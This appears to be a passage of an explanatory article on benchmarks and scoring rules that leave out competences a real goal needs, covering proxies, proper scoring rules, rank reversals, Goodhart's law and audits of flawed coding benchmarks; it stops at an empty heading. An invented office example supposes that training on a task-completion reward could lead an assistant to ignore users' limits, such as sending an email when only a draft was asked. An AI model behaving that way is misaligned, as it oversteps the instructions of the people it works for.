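# When a scoring rule leaves out a competence that the real goal needs

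## What a scoring rule is and what it means to leave a competence out

A scoring rule is a procedure that turns the recorded behaviour of a system into a number, the score. A school exam with its marking scheme is a scoring rule, and so is a program that asks a chatbot a thousand questions and counts the right answers. People build such rules because what they want from a system, the real goal, is usually hard to measure. For example, a hospital may want an AI assistant that helps its doctors treat patients well. It can't observe that before buying one, so it checks how many medical exam questions the assistant answers correctly. The exam result is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the real goal.

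Proxies are common outside computing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists examples such as test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Each number is connected to what people care about but covers only part of it. For example, a pupil may learn at school to work well with others, but a multiple-choice test gives no marks for that.

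A competence is an ability that varies between systems and affects how well they serve the real goal. Most real goals need several competences. A score that gives credit for only some of them will mislead, in a predictable direction, anyone who reads it as a measure of the whole.

### Benchmarks and graders

In AI research the usual scoring rule is part of a benchmark, a set of tasks with a method for marking the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and described each one by its phenomenon, task and metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it matches the correct one on file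 exactly.

Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes the central task of test design as connecting a latent property, such as reasoning capability, to a concrete measurement, such as a reasoning test. Reports of results often skip that connection. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the research community often presents benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Steed and Bergman criticise claims of "mathematical reasoning" that rest on accuracy at answering maths problems for the same reason.

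The grader is whatever scores an output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes three kinds in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Code-based graders compare pieces of text or run software tests. Model-based graders are language models that judge an output, often against a written set of criteria called a rubric. Human graders are slower and more expensive, and developers use their verdicts to check the model-based graders.

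In an automated evaluation, a program or a model scores the outputs without a person judging each one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines the term in much the same way. Most benchmarks rely on automation for at least part of the score. Of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact match, 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings; some used more than one.

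The people who write the answer key, tests or rubric decide in advance what earns credit. If they leave out an ability, it earns no credit, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

### Comparing, choosing and training

People use scores mainly to compare systems. Keller and colleagues note that researchers rely heavily on standardised benchmarks to compare models with one another and over time. Developers also compare successive versions of their own products to find out whether a change improved the product or broke something that used to work.

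Comparing models often leads to choosing one. Anthropic points out that when a stronger model comes out, a team with a good set of tests can find its strengths and upgrade in days, while a team without one faces weeks of testing. Governments also choose between models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, lists procurement as one of the decisions that sound evaluation should inform, but says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. NIST also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage.

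Finally, developers use scores to train systems. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task and receives a number, the reward, for each one. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make behaviour like that in the well-rewarded attempts more likely. A reward model is a second model that has learned, usually from people's choices between pairs of answers, to predict how highly people would rate an output. Its predictions can serve as the reward when no program can check an answer and asking a person every time would cost too much.

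A reward is a score whether it comes from a program or a reward model, and the rule that produces it can leave out a competence. Anthropic describes evaluations as a source of metrics for researchers to optimise against. Researchers can do this without this kind of training, by rewriting instructions or keeping whichever version scores best. Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection or training drives systems toward a higher score.

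### The narrower meaning in statistics

Statisticians use "scoring rule" more narrowly, for a rule that scores probability forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. The Brier score, a well-known rule, penalizes the forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If the forecaster states 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 1, which claims that rain is certain, raises it to 0.30. The expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the probability they actually believe.

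A scoring rule is proper if stating one's actual belief earns the best expected score. Not every plausible rule is proper. For example, the penalty could be the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), instead of the square of that difference. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve the expected score.

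A scoring rule, in the broad sense, is any procedure that turns behaviour into a number. A proper scoring rule is a special case, and it can omit a competence like any other scoring rule. For example, a proper rule for rain forecasts removes the incentive to misstate a belief about rain, but it gives a forecaster no credit for also being good at predicting floods.

### What omission means exactly

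Write V for true value, meaning how well a system serves the real goal, and S for the score. Suppose that true value depends on two competences, X and Y, and that the score depends on X alone:

V = V(X, Y)  and  S = S(X).

Y is an omitted competence if changing Y while holding X fixed changes the true value V but not the score S. In the simplest case, V = aX + bY, with a and b both positive, and S = X. Neth studies a more general version called a "subset proxy", in which true value depends on n features of the world and the proxy depends on only k of them, with k < n.

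The condition that X stays fixed matters because systems that are good at X may also tend to be good at Y, in which case systems that are better at Y will tend to score higher. Y is still an omitted competence, because a system that improved only at Y would not score higher. The correlation affects how much damage the omission does.

Whether a score leaves out a needed competence also depends on the goal. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They find it reasonable to infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much less reasonable to infer that it reasons like a human expert. Human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and olympiad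 results provide almost no evidence about those. The same score therefore leaves out competences needed for the broader goal but not for the narrower one.

Psychologists who design tests use the term content validity for whether a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. A score that omits a competence lacks content validity. Many benchmarks could have this problem, since Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of those they reviewed defined their phenomenon as a composite of several abilities. They advise designers to measure the components separately and to state which aspects they have excluded.

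### An invented example with three assistants

Suppose an office wants an AI assistant that completes tasks and stays within its instructions, for instance by not sending an email when the user asked only for a draft. Both competences run from 0 to 100, and the office cares about them equally, so an assistant's true value is their average. The scoring rule counts only completed tasks.

| Assistant | Task completion (X) | Staying within instructions (Y) | Score (X only) | True value (average of X and Y) |
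|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 70 | 67.5 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The score ranks the assistants A, B, C, but their order by true value is C, B, A. All three pairs are rank reversals, meaning that the score puts them in the opposite order to true value. The equal weights are an assumption, and an office that cared far more about completion would rank the assistants as the score does.

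Ranking assistants by completion alone produces a systematic error. For any two assistants, the difference in true value is half the difference in completion plus half the difference in staying within instructions. The completion score leaves out the second term, which always favours the assistant that is better at staying within instructions. So whenever the score ranks two assistants in the wrong order, the one it places too low is the one with more of the omitted competence. Anyone who knows which competence is missing can therefore predict the direction of the error before seeing any results.

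Unlike the error from leaving out a competence, random error shrinks as tasks are added. Suppose each assistant attempts 100 independent tasks, with a true completion rate of 80% for A and 70% for B. The standard error of the difference is roughly 6 percentage points, so B will score higher than A by luck about one time in twenty. With 10,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and B will practically never score higher. In this example, the added tasks make the ranking slightly worse, because B is the better assistant and could only rank first by luck. They give a more precise estimate of completion rate, which is the wrong measure to rank by.

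Evaluators still have good reasons to want many items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends calculating statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference, to decide how many items a test needs. This calculation addresses noise, which Keller and colleagues treat as a separate problem from validity. Bean and colleagues argue that a small, well-sampled set of tasks can be a more valid measure than a larger one. But even perfect sampling would not help the office in the example, because it would still grade every task on completion alone. The office would have to change its scoring rule to also grade the same tasks for staying within instructions.

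### Ranking systems and optimising them

An omission raises two questions that people easily confuse. Does the score rank existing systems correctly? What happens to systems once people select or train them by that score?

In the ranking question, scoring doesn't change the systems. An office that trusts the score picks A and gets a true value of 60 instead of the 70 that C would have given, but a better scoring rule would put the assistants in the right order at once.

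Training changes the systems themselves. Suppose C's developers train it with completion as the reward, and its completion rate rises from 60 to 75. If the gain comes from better planning, C may stay at 80 for keeping within instructions, which would raise its true value from 70 to 77.5. If it comes from ignoring users' limits, and C falls to 50 for keeping within instructions, its true value drops to 62.5. Both versions score 75, so the developers cannot tell from the score which one they have.

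Whether a score ranks existing systems correctly does not settle whether it is a good target for training. If the assistants that complete the most tasks also happen to be the most careful with instructions, the score will rank them correctly, but training on it may still make them less careful. A score that ranks existing systems badly can also be a useful target for a while. Neth argues that maximising an incomplete proxy eventually does harm under plausible conditions, but allows that it can improve things in the short run.

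Selection can use a score only to rank options, or it can optimise for the score. An office that chooses once among finished products uses only the ranking. A developer that tests twenty versions a week, keeps the top scorer and builds the next versions from it is optimising, even without reinforcement learning. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, applies to this second case. Salaudeen and colleagues raise the same worry that further training on a benchmark may amount to "teaching to the test" if the benchmark does not capture the capability that developers care about.

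Anthropic gives an example from its work on web search in Claude. If tests check only whether a model searches when it should, the resulting model may search for almost everything. Such tests leave out the competence of recognising when a search is unnecessary. The team therefore wrote tests with both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance still took many rounds of changes to the model's instructions and to the tests.

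## How omission differs from other faults in a score

A score that leaves out no competence can still rank systems wrongly, for example because it weights the competences badly or because the program that marks the answers contains a mistake. These faults look alike on a leaderboard, since each can put the worse system on top, but they need different repairs. The table gives a test for each.

| Fault | What to try | Result if the score has this fault |
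|---|---|---|
| Omission | Improve one needed competence and nothing else | The score stays the same |
| Wrong weight | Improve one needed competence and nothing else | The score rises, but by too much or too little compared with other competences |
| Random noise | Run the same evaluation many times | Scores scatter, and their average settles down |
| Credit for something irrelevant | Change only something the real goal doesn't need | The score moves |
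| Unrepresentative mix of items | Reweight the existing items to match real use | The ranking changes |
| Grader error | Ask careful people to mark the same outputs for the same task | Their marks differ from the grader's |

Although nobody can improve a single competence of a finished model at will, evaluators can often edit only the part of a recorded output that shows that competence, then grade the output again.

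### Three kinds of proxy

Neth separates three ways a proxy can fall short of the real goal. A subset proxy omits some features. Another kind of proxy includes all the features but combines them with a simpler formula. For example, the true value may be αx + βy, and people who don't know α and β may use x + y instead. Both features still count, but their weights are wrong.

A correlated proxy depends on none of the features people care about, only on something that tends to go along with them. An office that bought whichever assistant cost the most would be using price as a correlated proxy. Strictly speaking, such a proxy omits every competence, because an assistant that improved at the same price would score no higher. It also gives credit for something irrelevant, which in this case is the price itself.

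### Tests that are too narrow or too broad

Specialists in educational testing made a similar distinction decades ago. They call the ability that a test should measure its construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick names two main threats to a test's validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where the test is too broad and scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick calls these differences "reliable", meaning that, unlike random noise, they would recur if the same people retook the test.

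Omission is close to construct underrepresentation, but it also depends on how people use the score. A test that covers reading completely still omits needed competences if a school uses it to choose pupils for a science course.

Irrelevant variance can push scores in either direction. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. Messick also mentions the opposite case, in which pupils score too high on a reading test because they already know the passage well. Benchmarks can be too easy in a similar way. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve language models on questions about Indian financial regulation. In 62 of the questions, the model had to decide whether two passages contradict each other, and the right answer to 53 of those was "No". A program that always answers "No" would therefore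 get 85.5%. The models averaged 91.5%, only six percentage points higher, and two of them did worse than the program would.

A score that omits a competence underrates systems that are strong in it, while a score that rewards an irrelevant ability overrates systems that have it. According to Messick, every assessment has both faults to some extent.

Messick also discusses a fault that fits neither description. Suppose a college uses an algebra test to decide which students are ready for calculus, and adds up the marks for several skills. A student can then make up for being very weak at one skill by doing well at another, even if calculus needs all of them. Every skill counts towards the total, so the test omits nothing. The fault lies in adding the marks together, and setting a minimum mark for each skill might correct it.

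### Why no weight is worse than a wrong weight

A ranking alone may not show whether a competence has too little weight or none. In the example of the office and its three assistants, suppose completing tasks has a weight of ¾ and staying within instructions ¼, instead of equal weights. The totals are then 70 for A, 68.75 for B and 65 for C. This puts the assistants in the same order as counting completion alone, which is the reverse of the correct order.

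The difference appears when an assistant changes. If B's figure for staying within instructions rises from 65 to 75, its weighted total rises to 71.25 and it overtakes A. Under the completion score, B would still rank below A even if it stayed within instructions perfectly.

The gap between a wrong weight and no weight can be much larger when people use the weights to decide where to put their effort. Suppose a developer divides a fixed budget among several competences, and competence j gets a share fⱼ. Let true value be

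V = Σ cⱼ ln fⱼ,

where cⱼ says how much competence j matters. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns: doubling a competence's share always adds the same amount of value, so each further unit of effort adds less than the one before.

A little more effort on competence j adds value at the rate cⱼ / fⱼ. At the best split this rate is the same for every competence, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving effort from one to another. It follows that the best shares are proportional to the true weights. Write C for the sum of all the cⱼ, and wⱼ = cⱼ / C for the true weights scaled to add up to 1. The best split is then fⱼ = wⱼ. A developer who believes that the weights are vⱼ will choose fⱼ = vⱼ instead, and will lose

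L = C Σ wⱼ ln(wⱼ / vⱼ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the assumed weights, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only if the two are identical.

If two competences are equally important but their assumed weights are ¾ and ¼, the loss per unit of C is ½ ln(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼), or about −0.203 + 0.347 = 0.144. The loss grows as the second weight shrinks.

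| Assumed weights (true weights ½, ½) | Loss per unit of total weight C |
|---|---|
| ½, ½ | 0 |
| ¾, ¼ | 0.14 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 |
| 1, 0 | infinite |

The loss is infinite because the logarithm falls without limit as a share approaches zero. This assumes that a system with none of one competence is infinitely bad, which is rarely true. With square roots instead, assumed weights of ¾ and ¼ would produce a loss of 0.07, and weights of 1 and 0 would produce a loss of 0.21. The loss from leaving the competence out is then finite, but still about three times as large.

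If returns don't diminish, the advantage of a wrong weight over no weight can disappear. Suppose true value is 0.4 times the share of the budget spent on the first competence plus 0.6 times the share spent on the second. A developer who believes the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 will spend the whole budget on the first competence, and so will one who gives the second no weight. Both get a value of 0.4 instead of the possible 0.6. So a missing weight does more damage than a wrong one when the first bit of effort on a neglected competence adds a lot of value.

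### Noise and the mix of items

Some benchmarks are so noisy relative to what they measure that the noise can hide real differences. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined three benchmarks in which an AI system must make existing software run faster. Each task comes with a reference patch, a code change that achieved the speedup. Chen and colleagues reran 740 of these patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

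In one of the benchmarks, SWE-Perf, the typical reference patch changed running time by 0.03%, while results for a single patch typically varied by 1.41 percentage points between runs. Only 11 of its 140 tasks still met the benchmark's own standard for a real speedup in every run. SWE-Perf doesn't omit speed, because a patch that made the software much faster would score higher. Results on the other two benchmarks varied more from run to run, but their typical patches cut running time by more than half, so the variation mattered little.

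More runs don't correct an unrepresentative mix of items. Suppose model P gets 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, while model Q gets 90% and 60%. On a benchmark with nine easy questions for every hard one, P scores 89.5% and Q scores 87%. If users ask equal numbers of easy and hard questions, Q is better, with 75% right compared with 67.5% for P. Reweighting the existing results to half easy and half hard puts the models in the right order without new questions.

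*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the error that a mismatch of this kind can cause. It places every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measures W, the average distance the questions would have to move along that scale to match the mix the evaluator wants. If the accuracy gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the benchmark can misstate their overall gap by at most L × W. With L = 0.5 and W = 0.1, for example, the error is at most 5 percentage points, so the benchmark will rank two models correctly if they differ by more than that on the intended mix.

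Sun and colleagues analysed 25 benchmarks, of which 10 were at least 0.1 away from an even spread over the scale. They defend an even spread as the neutral choice for someone who knows nothing about where models will differ. An evaluator who knows which questions users ask might prefer one of the uneven benchmarks, so the count doesn't show that those 10 are faulty.

Reweighting fails if the benchmark has no questions of some kind. Without hard questions, P beats Q by 95% to 90%, and no weights can reverse that. Sun and colleagues call a stretch of the scale with no questions a coverage gap. They prove that if a model improves only within such a gap, no statistical test based on the benchmark can reliably detect the improvement, however often one repeats the questions. This is omission, and the missing competence is the ability to answer questions of that difficulty. In practice, a model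 that gets better at these questions usually gets better at questions of similar difficulty too, so the score reflects some of the gain.

A benchmark can give credit for an ability that every model tested so far has. In Pall's benchmark, all twelve models answered the same 143 of the 406 questions correctly. These questions are easy to mistake for an omission because they don't separate the models, but a new model that couldn't answer them would score much lower.

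### Forecasts of several quantities at once

Proper scoring rules are a harder case for the definition. A forecaster might predict wind speed in two neighbouring towns. A power company that wants to know how likely the wind is to drop in both at once needs the correlation between the two wind speeds as well as a good forecast for each.

The continuous ranked probability score, a common proper rule, compares the forecast distribution for a single quantity with the outcome. If the company applies it to each town separately, it omits the skill of forecasting correlation between towns, because the forecaster can state any correlation and get the same score. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, confirm that the score is insensitive to changes in correlation.

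The energy score extends the same idea to several quantities together. It is strictly proper, so only the true joint distribution earns the best expected score. Any mistake about the correlation therefore worsens the expected score, which means the energy score doesn't omit the correlation, but the change may be small. In Ziel and Berk's calculations, forecasting a correlation of 0.3 when the true one is −0.8 changes the score by only 5%. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which mistaking perfect correlation for none changes it by 7%.

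Researchers disagree about how serious this is. A change of 5% is easy to detect if scores fluctuate by 1% and hard if they fluctuate by 50%, so the percentage alone is not enough to judge by. Alexander and colleagues report that Ziel and Berk, contrary to the earlier work, judged the energy score the best of the rules in their simulations. Alexander and colleagues ran simulations with models fitted to financial data and preferred a rival, the variogram score. The energy score's weakness differs from omission because more data helps. With few forecasts, the energy score may be no better than a rule that ignores correlation at telling forecasters apart by their grasp of correlation. With enough forecasts the difference will show, whereas the town-by-town score, used alone, can never reveal it.

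The variogram score gives no credit for getting the overall level right, because it compares only the differences between quantities, |yᵢ − yⱼ|, in the outcome with those the forecast implied. If a forecast is too high by the same amount b everywhere, the error cancels out, since (yᵢ + b) − (yⱼ + b) = yᵢ − yⱼ. The score is proper, meaning that the true distribution gets the best expected score, but it is not strictly proper, because some wrong distributions get that score too. Propriety alone doesn't rule out omissions within the forecast being scored, but strict propriety does.

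### Marking the same outputs by another rule

Two recent studies show why it doesn't follow, when two scoring rules rank the same outputs differently, that one of them leaves something out.

The other two benchmarks in the study by Chen and colleagues are GSO and SWE-fficiency. GSO counts the tasks on which the AI system's patch works and is at least as fast as the reference patch. SWE-fficiency divides the system's speedup by the reference speedup on each task, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean. Each task adds 1 divided by its ratio to the mean's denominator, and a larger denominator lowers the score. A patch that matches the reference speedup adds 1, while a patch at the 0.001 floor adds 1,000. As a result, the worst ten of the 498 tasks carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a system's score.

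Eight systems appear on both leaderboards, and the official rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 possible pairs. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to both benchmarks, the number of disagreements fell to 6. When they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to both, it rose to 11. The benchmarks have different tasks, so these figures mix the effects of the rule and the tasks. For a cleaner comparison, Chen and colleagues kept the SWE-fficiency results and changed only the floor, raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 so that a failed task adds at most 2. This reversed 8 of the 28 pairs and moved Claude Opus 4.5 from first place to third.

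This dispute is mostly about weights. Both versions of the SWE-fficiency rule penalise failure, but they differ on how many good results make up for one failure. A user who needs to avoid disasters may want the harsher version. Each rule does ignore some differences. GSO gives no credit for exceeding the reference speed, and with a floor of 0.5, a patch that gets a tenth of the reference speedup scores the same as one that gets a third.

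Chen and colleagues also point to an omission that no change of formula could fix. Engineers who speed up software in real work usually have to find out first which part is slow. The benchmarks often include that information in the task, so finding the slow part earns nothing. This omission would remain even if every rule ranked the eight systems in the same order.

In the second study, Pall marked the same answers to the questions on financial regulation in two ways. A strict program compared the wording and numbers of each answer with a reference answer, and a small language model judged most of the answers right or wrong. The two rankings of the twelve models had a correlation of −0.27. This shows no sign of agreement, but it doesn't show that the rankings run in opposite directions, because a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance with so few models (p = 0.39). On the questions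 marked both ways, the strict program rejected 99 answers from the model it ranked last, and the language model accepted 93 of those.

Neither the strict program nor the judge is a reliable standard. The program can reject a correct answer because it includes working. When Pall checked eight calculations by a human annotator that the program had marked wrong, all eight agreed with the reference in substance. The judge also makes mistakes, and it agreed with a second judging model on only 79.9% of the answers that both marked. Pall found that answer length didn't explain the gap between the rankings once he allowed for the type of question and the model.

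Whether one of the rules omits a competence depends on the real goal. If a company feeds the answers into software that accepts only one format, models need to keep to that format, and the judge gives no credit for doing so. If people read the answers, the strict program penalises models for something that hardly matters. Messick makes the same point about the ability to communicate mathematical ideas, which could count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that US teaching standards describe.

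### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Grader errors have affected some of the best-known benchmarks in AI, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a bug report and the code, but not the tests that decide whether its repair counts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The audit covered only problems chosen because a model struggled with them, so its results are weak evidence about the other 362.

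In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict. One of these tests imports a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something that wasn't part of the task. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check fixes for three.

These tests do measure the ability to repair software, so their faults are not omissions. They fail some systems that have the ability, even though an engineer who checked the same repairs against the bug report would pass them. They also reward having seen the original solution, which is irrelevant. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory, like the pupils who already know the passage in a reading test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered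 almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after an audit of 731 tasks, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers judged 34.1% broken. Again, many tests were too strict or checked requirements that the task did not state. But others checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The agents judged this the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

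When a task's test passes half-finished work, finishing the job earns no extra credit, so the score for that task omits thoroughness. If other tasks have tests that fail incomplete work, the benchmark as a whole still counts thoroughness but gives it too little weight. The whole benchmark would omit thoroughness if all its tests had the same gap.

Audits of this kind are better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that check too little. The audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that a model often failed, which is where tests that reject correct work show up. If a test accepts incomplete work, the model passes, so nobody has a reason to check that test again.

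## When leaving out a competence changes the ranking

A score that leaves out a competence puts two systems in the wrong order only if the lower-ranked system is far enough ahead in that competence. The required lead depends on how much the competence matters and on the gap between the two scores. This assumes for now that the systems are fixed and that nobody has tuned them to the score.

### The condition for a reversal

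Suppose the score counts only competence X, while true value is

V = (1 − w)X + wY,

where w is the weight of the omitted competence Y. Assistant A leads B by p points in X, and B leads A by q points in Y. Subtracting A's true value from B's gives wq − (1 − w)p, so B is the better assistant when

wq > (1 − w)p,  or equivalently  w > p / (p + q).

In the office example, A scored 80 for completing tasks and 40 for staying within instructions, B scored 70 and 65, and C scored 60 and 80. B trails A by 10 points on the first measure but leads by 25 on the second, so it overtakes A once w, the weight on staying within instructions, exceeds 10/35, or 0.286. C overtakes A at 20/60, or 0.333, and B at 10/25, or 0.4.

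| Weight on staying within instructions (w) | Order by true value |
|---|---|
| Below 0.286 | A, B, C (same as the score) |
| 0.286 to 0.333 | B, A, C |
| 0.333 to 0.4 | B, C, A |
| Above 0.4 | C, B, A |

An omitted competence can change the ranking even if it matters less than the measured one. B overtakes A once the weight on staying within instructions reaches about 0.29, because B's lead in staying within instructions is two and a half times A's lead in completion. The office should choose C if it is confident that w is above 0.4, even if it doesn't know the exact weight.

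Economists have studied the same problem in indices that rank countries. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) examined the United Nations' Human Development Index, which was then a simple average of figures for health, education and income. They call a comparison fully robust if no choice of weights reverses it, and prove that this happens exactly when the higher-ranked country is at least as good in every dimension. In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada, each by about 0.006. Australia was ahead of Sweden in all three dimensions, so no weights could reverse their order. But Canada was ahead of Ireland in health, and moving 0.05 of weight to health from each of the other two dimensions would have put Canada ahead overall.

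Foster and colleagues also measure how robust a comparison is. They divide the leader's margin at the initial weights by the sum of that margin and the other side's largest lead in any one dimension. If all the initial weight is on X, the result is p / (p + q), the weight at which the order flips. It is 0.286 for A over B and, starting from equal weights, 0.14 for Ireland over Canada.

All these thresholds depend on how much a point is worth. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that a small gain in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the opposite. If the 15 points between B and C in staying within instructions were worth only 5, C would need a weight of 0.67 to overtake B. Full robustness doesn't have this problem, because a system that is better at both competences stays better however we stretch or compress the two scales.

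### When the weaker competence decides

As with the algebra skills needed for calculus, strength in one competence can't always make up for weakness in another. An office that handles confidential files may have no use for an assistant that finishes everything but often ignores its instructions. Suppose, then, that true value is the lower of the two figures:

V = min(X, Y).

A is now worth 40, B 65 and C 60, so B is the best assistant, whereas C was the best with equal weights. Both formulas use the same figures and treat the two competences alike, so the office can't decide which assistant to buy just by knowing how important each competence is. It also has to know whether one competence can substitute for the other.

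Under this formula, the harm from the omission depends on which skill each assistant is weaker at. If every assistant were worse at completing tasks than at staying within instructions, as C is, completion alone would determine true value, and the completion score would rank them all correctly. If every assistant were worse at staying within instructions, as A and B are, the completion score would have no effect on true value.

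### How often the score misorders a pair

When there are many systems, the useful figure is the share of pairs that the score puts in the wrong order. Suppose that score and true value are jointly normal across the population (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve), with correlation ρ.

Draw two systems at random. The gap between their scores and the gap between their true values also have correlation ρ. In standard units, one can write the score gap as Z₁ and the value gap as ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and normal. On a plane, the point (Z₁, Z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The score gap changes sign across one line through the origin and the value gap across another. The two gaps have opposite signs in a pair of opposite wedges between these lines, each with an angle of arccos(ρ). Together the wedges take up 2 arccos(ρ) of the full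 circle of 2π, so

share of misordered pairs = arccos(ρ) / π.

To apply this to an omission, suppose that X and Y matter equally and vary equally, and that the correlation between them is r. The correlation between the score X and the true value is then

ρ = √((1 + r) / 2).

| Correlation between the two competences (r) | Correlation between score and true value (ρ) | Misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
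| 0.8 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 17% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 25% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |

When r = 0, the competences are unrelated, so in half of all pairs each member leads in one competence. The lead in Y is larger in half of those pairs, which gives the figure of a quarter.

The correlation ρ also indicates how much the errors matter. Picking the higher scorer of two random systems gives, on average, a fraction ρ of the gain over a coin toss that picking by true value would give. At r = 0.8, the score misorders a tenth of the pairs, but picking by score still achieves 95% of the possible gain because the misordered pairs tend to be close in true value. Choosing the best of many candidates raises further problems, which fall under Goodhart's law.

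A score can also be worse than a coin toss. Let V = aX + bY, with a and b positive and both competences scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The covariance between score and true value is a + br, which is negative when

r < −a / b.

If the scored and omitted competences have a strong enough negative correlation, a higher score predicts a lower true value. Since the correlation r can't fall below −1, this can happen only when the omitted competence counts for more than the scored one. If it counts twice as much, the reversal occurs when r is below −0.5, and at r = −0.8 the score puts 65% of pairs in the wrong order.

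If the two competences vary by different amounts, the comparison is between each one's weight multiplied by its standard deviation. This explains why the completion score ranked the three assistants exactly backwards even though the office weighted both competences equally. The assistants' figures for staying within instructions vary about twice as much as their completion figures, which puts the turning point near −0.5. The correlation between the two sets of figures is −0.99, well below that.

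### Why the omission may cost little

Correlations like that seem to be rare among AI systems. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at coding and science too, so a buyer who looks only at mathematics results will mostly choose well. If competences generally rise together, leaving one out shouldn't change the ranking much.

There is good evidence that competences are correlated in AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. If two equally important competences had a rank correlation of 0.73, leaving one out would misorder about 12% of pairs under the assumptions above.

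Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Across eight benchmarks, every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.82. Krakauer also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one such sum accounted for 90% of the variation. In tests of human abilities, the equivalent sum, which psychologists call a general factor, typically accounts for 40–60%. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor, using 156 models and ten benchmarks.

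The factor looks weaker in a broader and newer set of tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used benchmarks created since 2023, the first component captured about half the variance. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to do well at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions such as operating a computer, but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

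Krakauer reports negative correlations, but only after removing the general factor. Of the ten pairs among five benchmarks, seven were then negative, with an average of −0.24. This is poor evidence of a trade-off between competences. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so once it is removed, what remains of each model's five results must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that have equal variance and always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, even if they are otherwise random.

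### Choosing between close competitors

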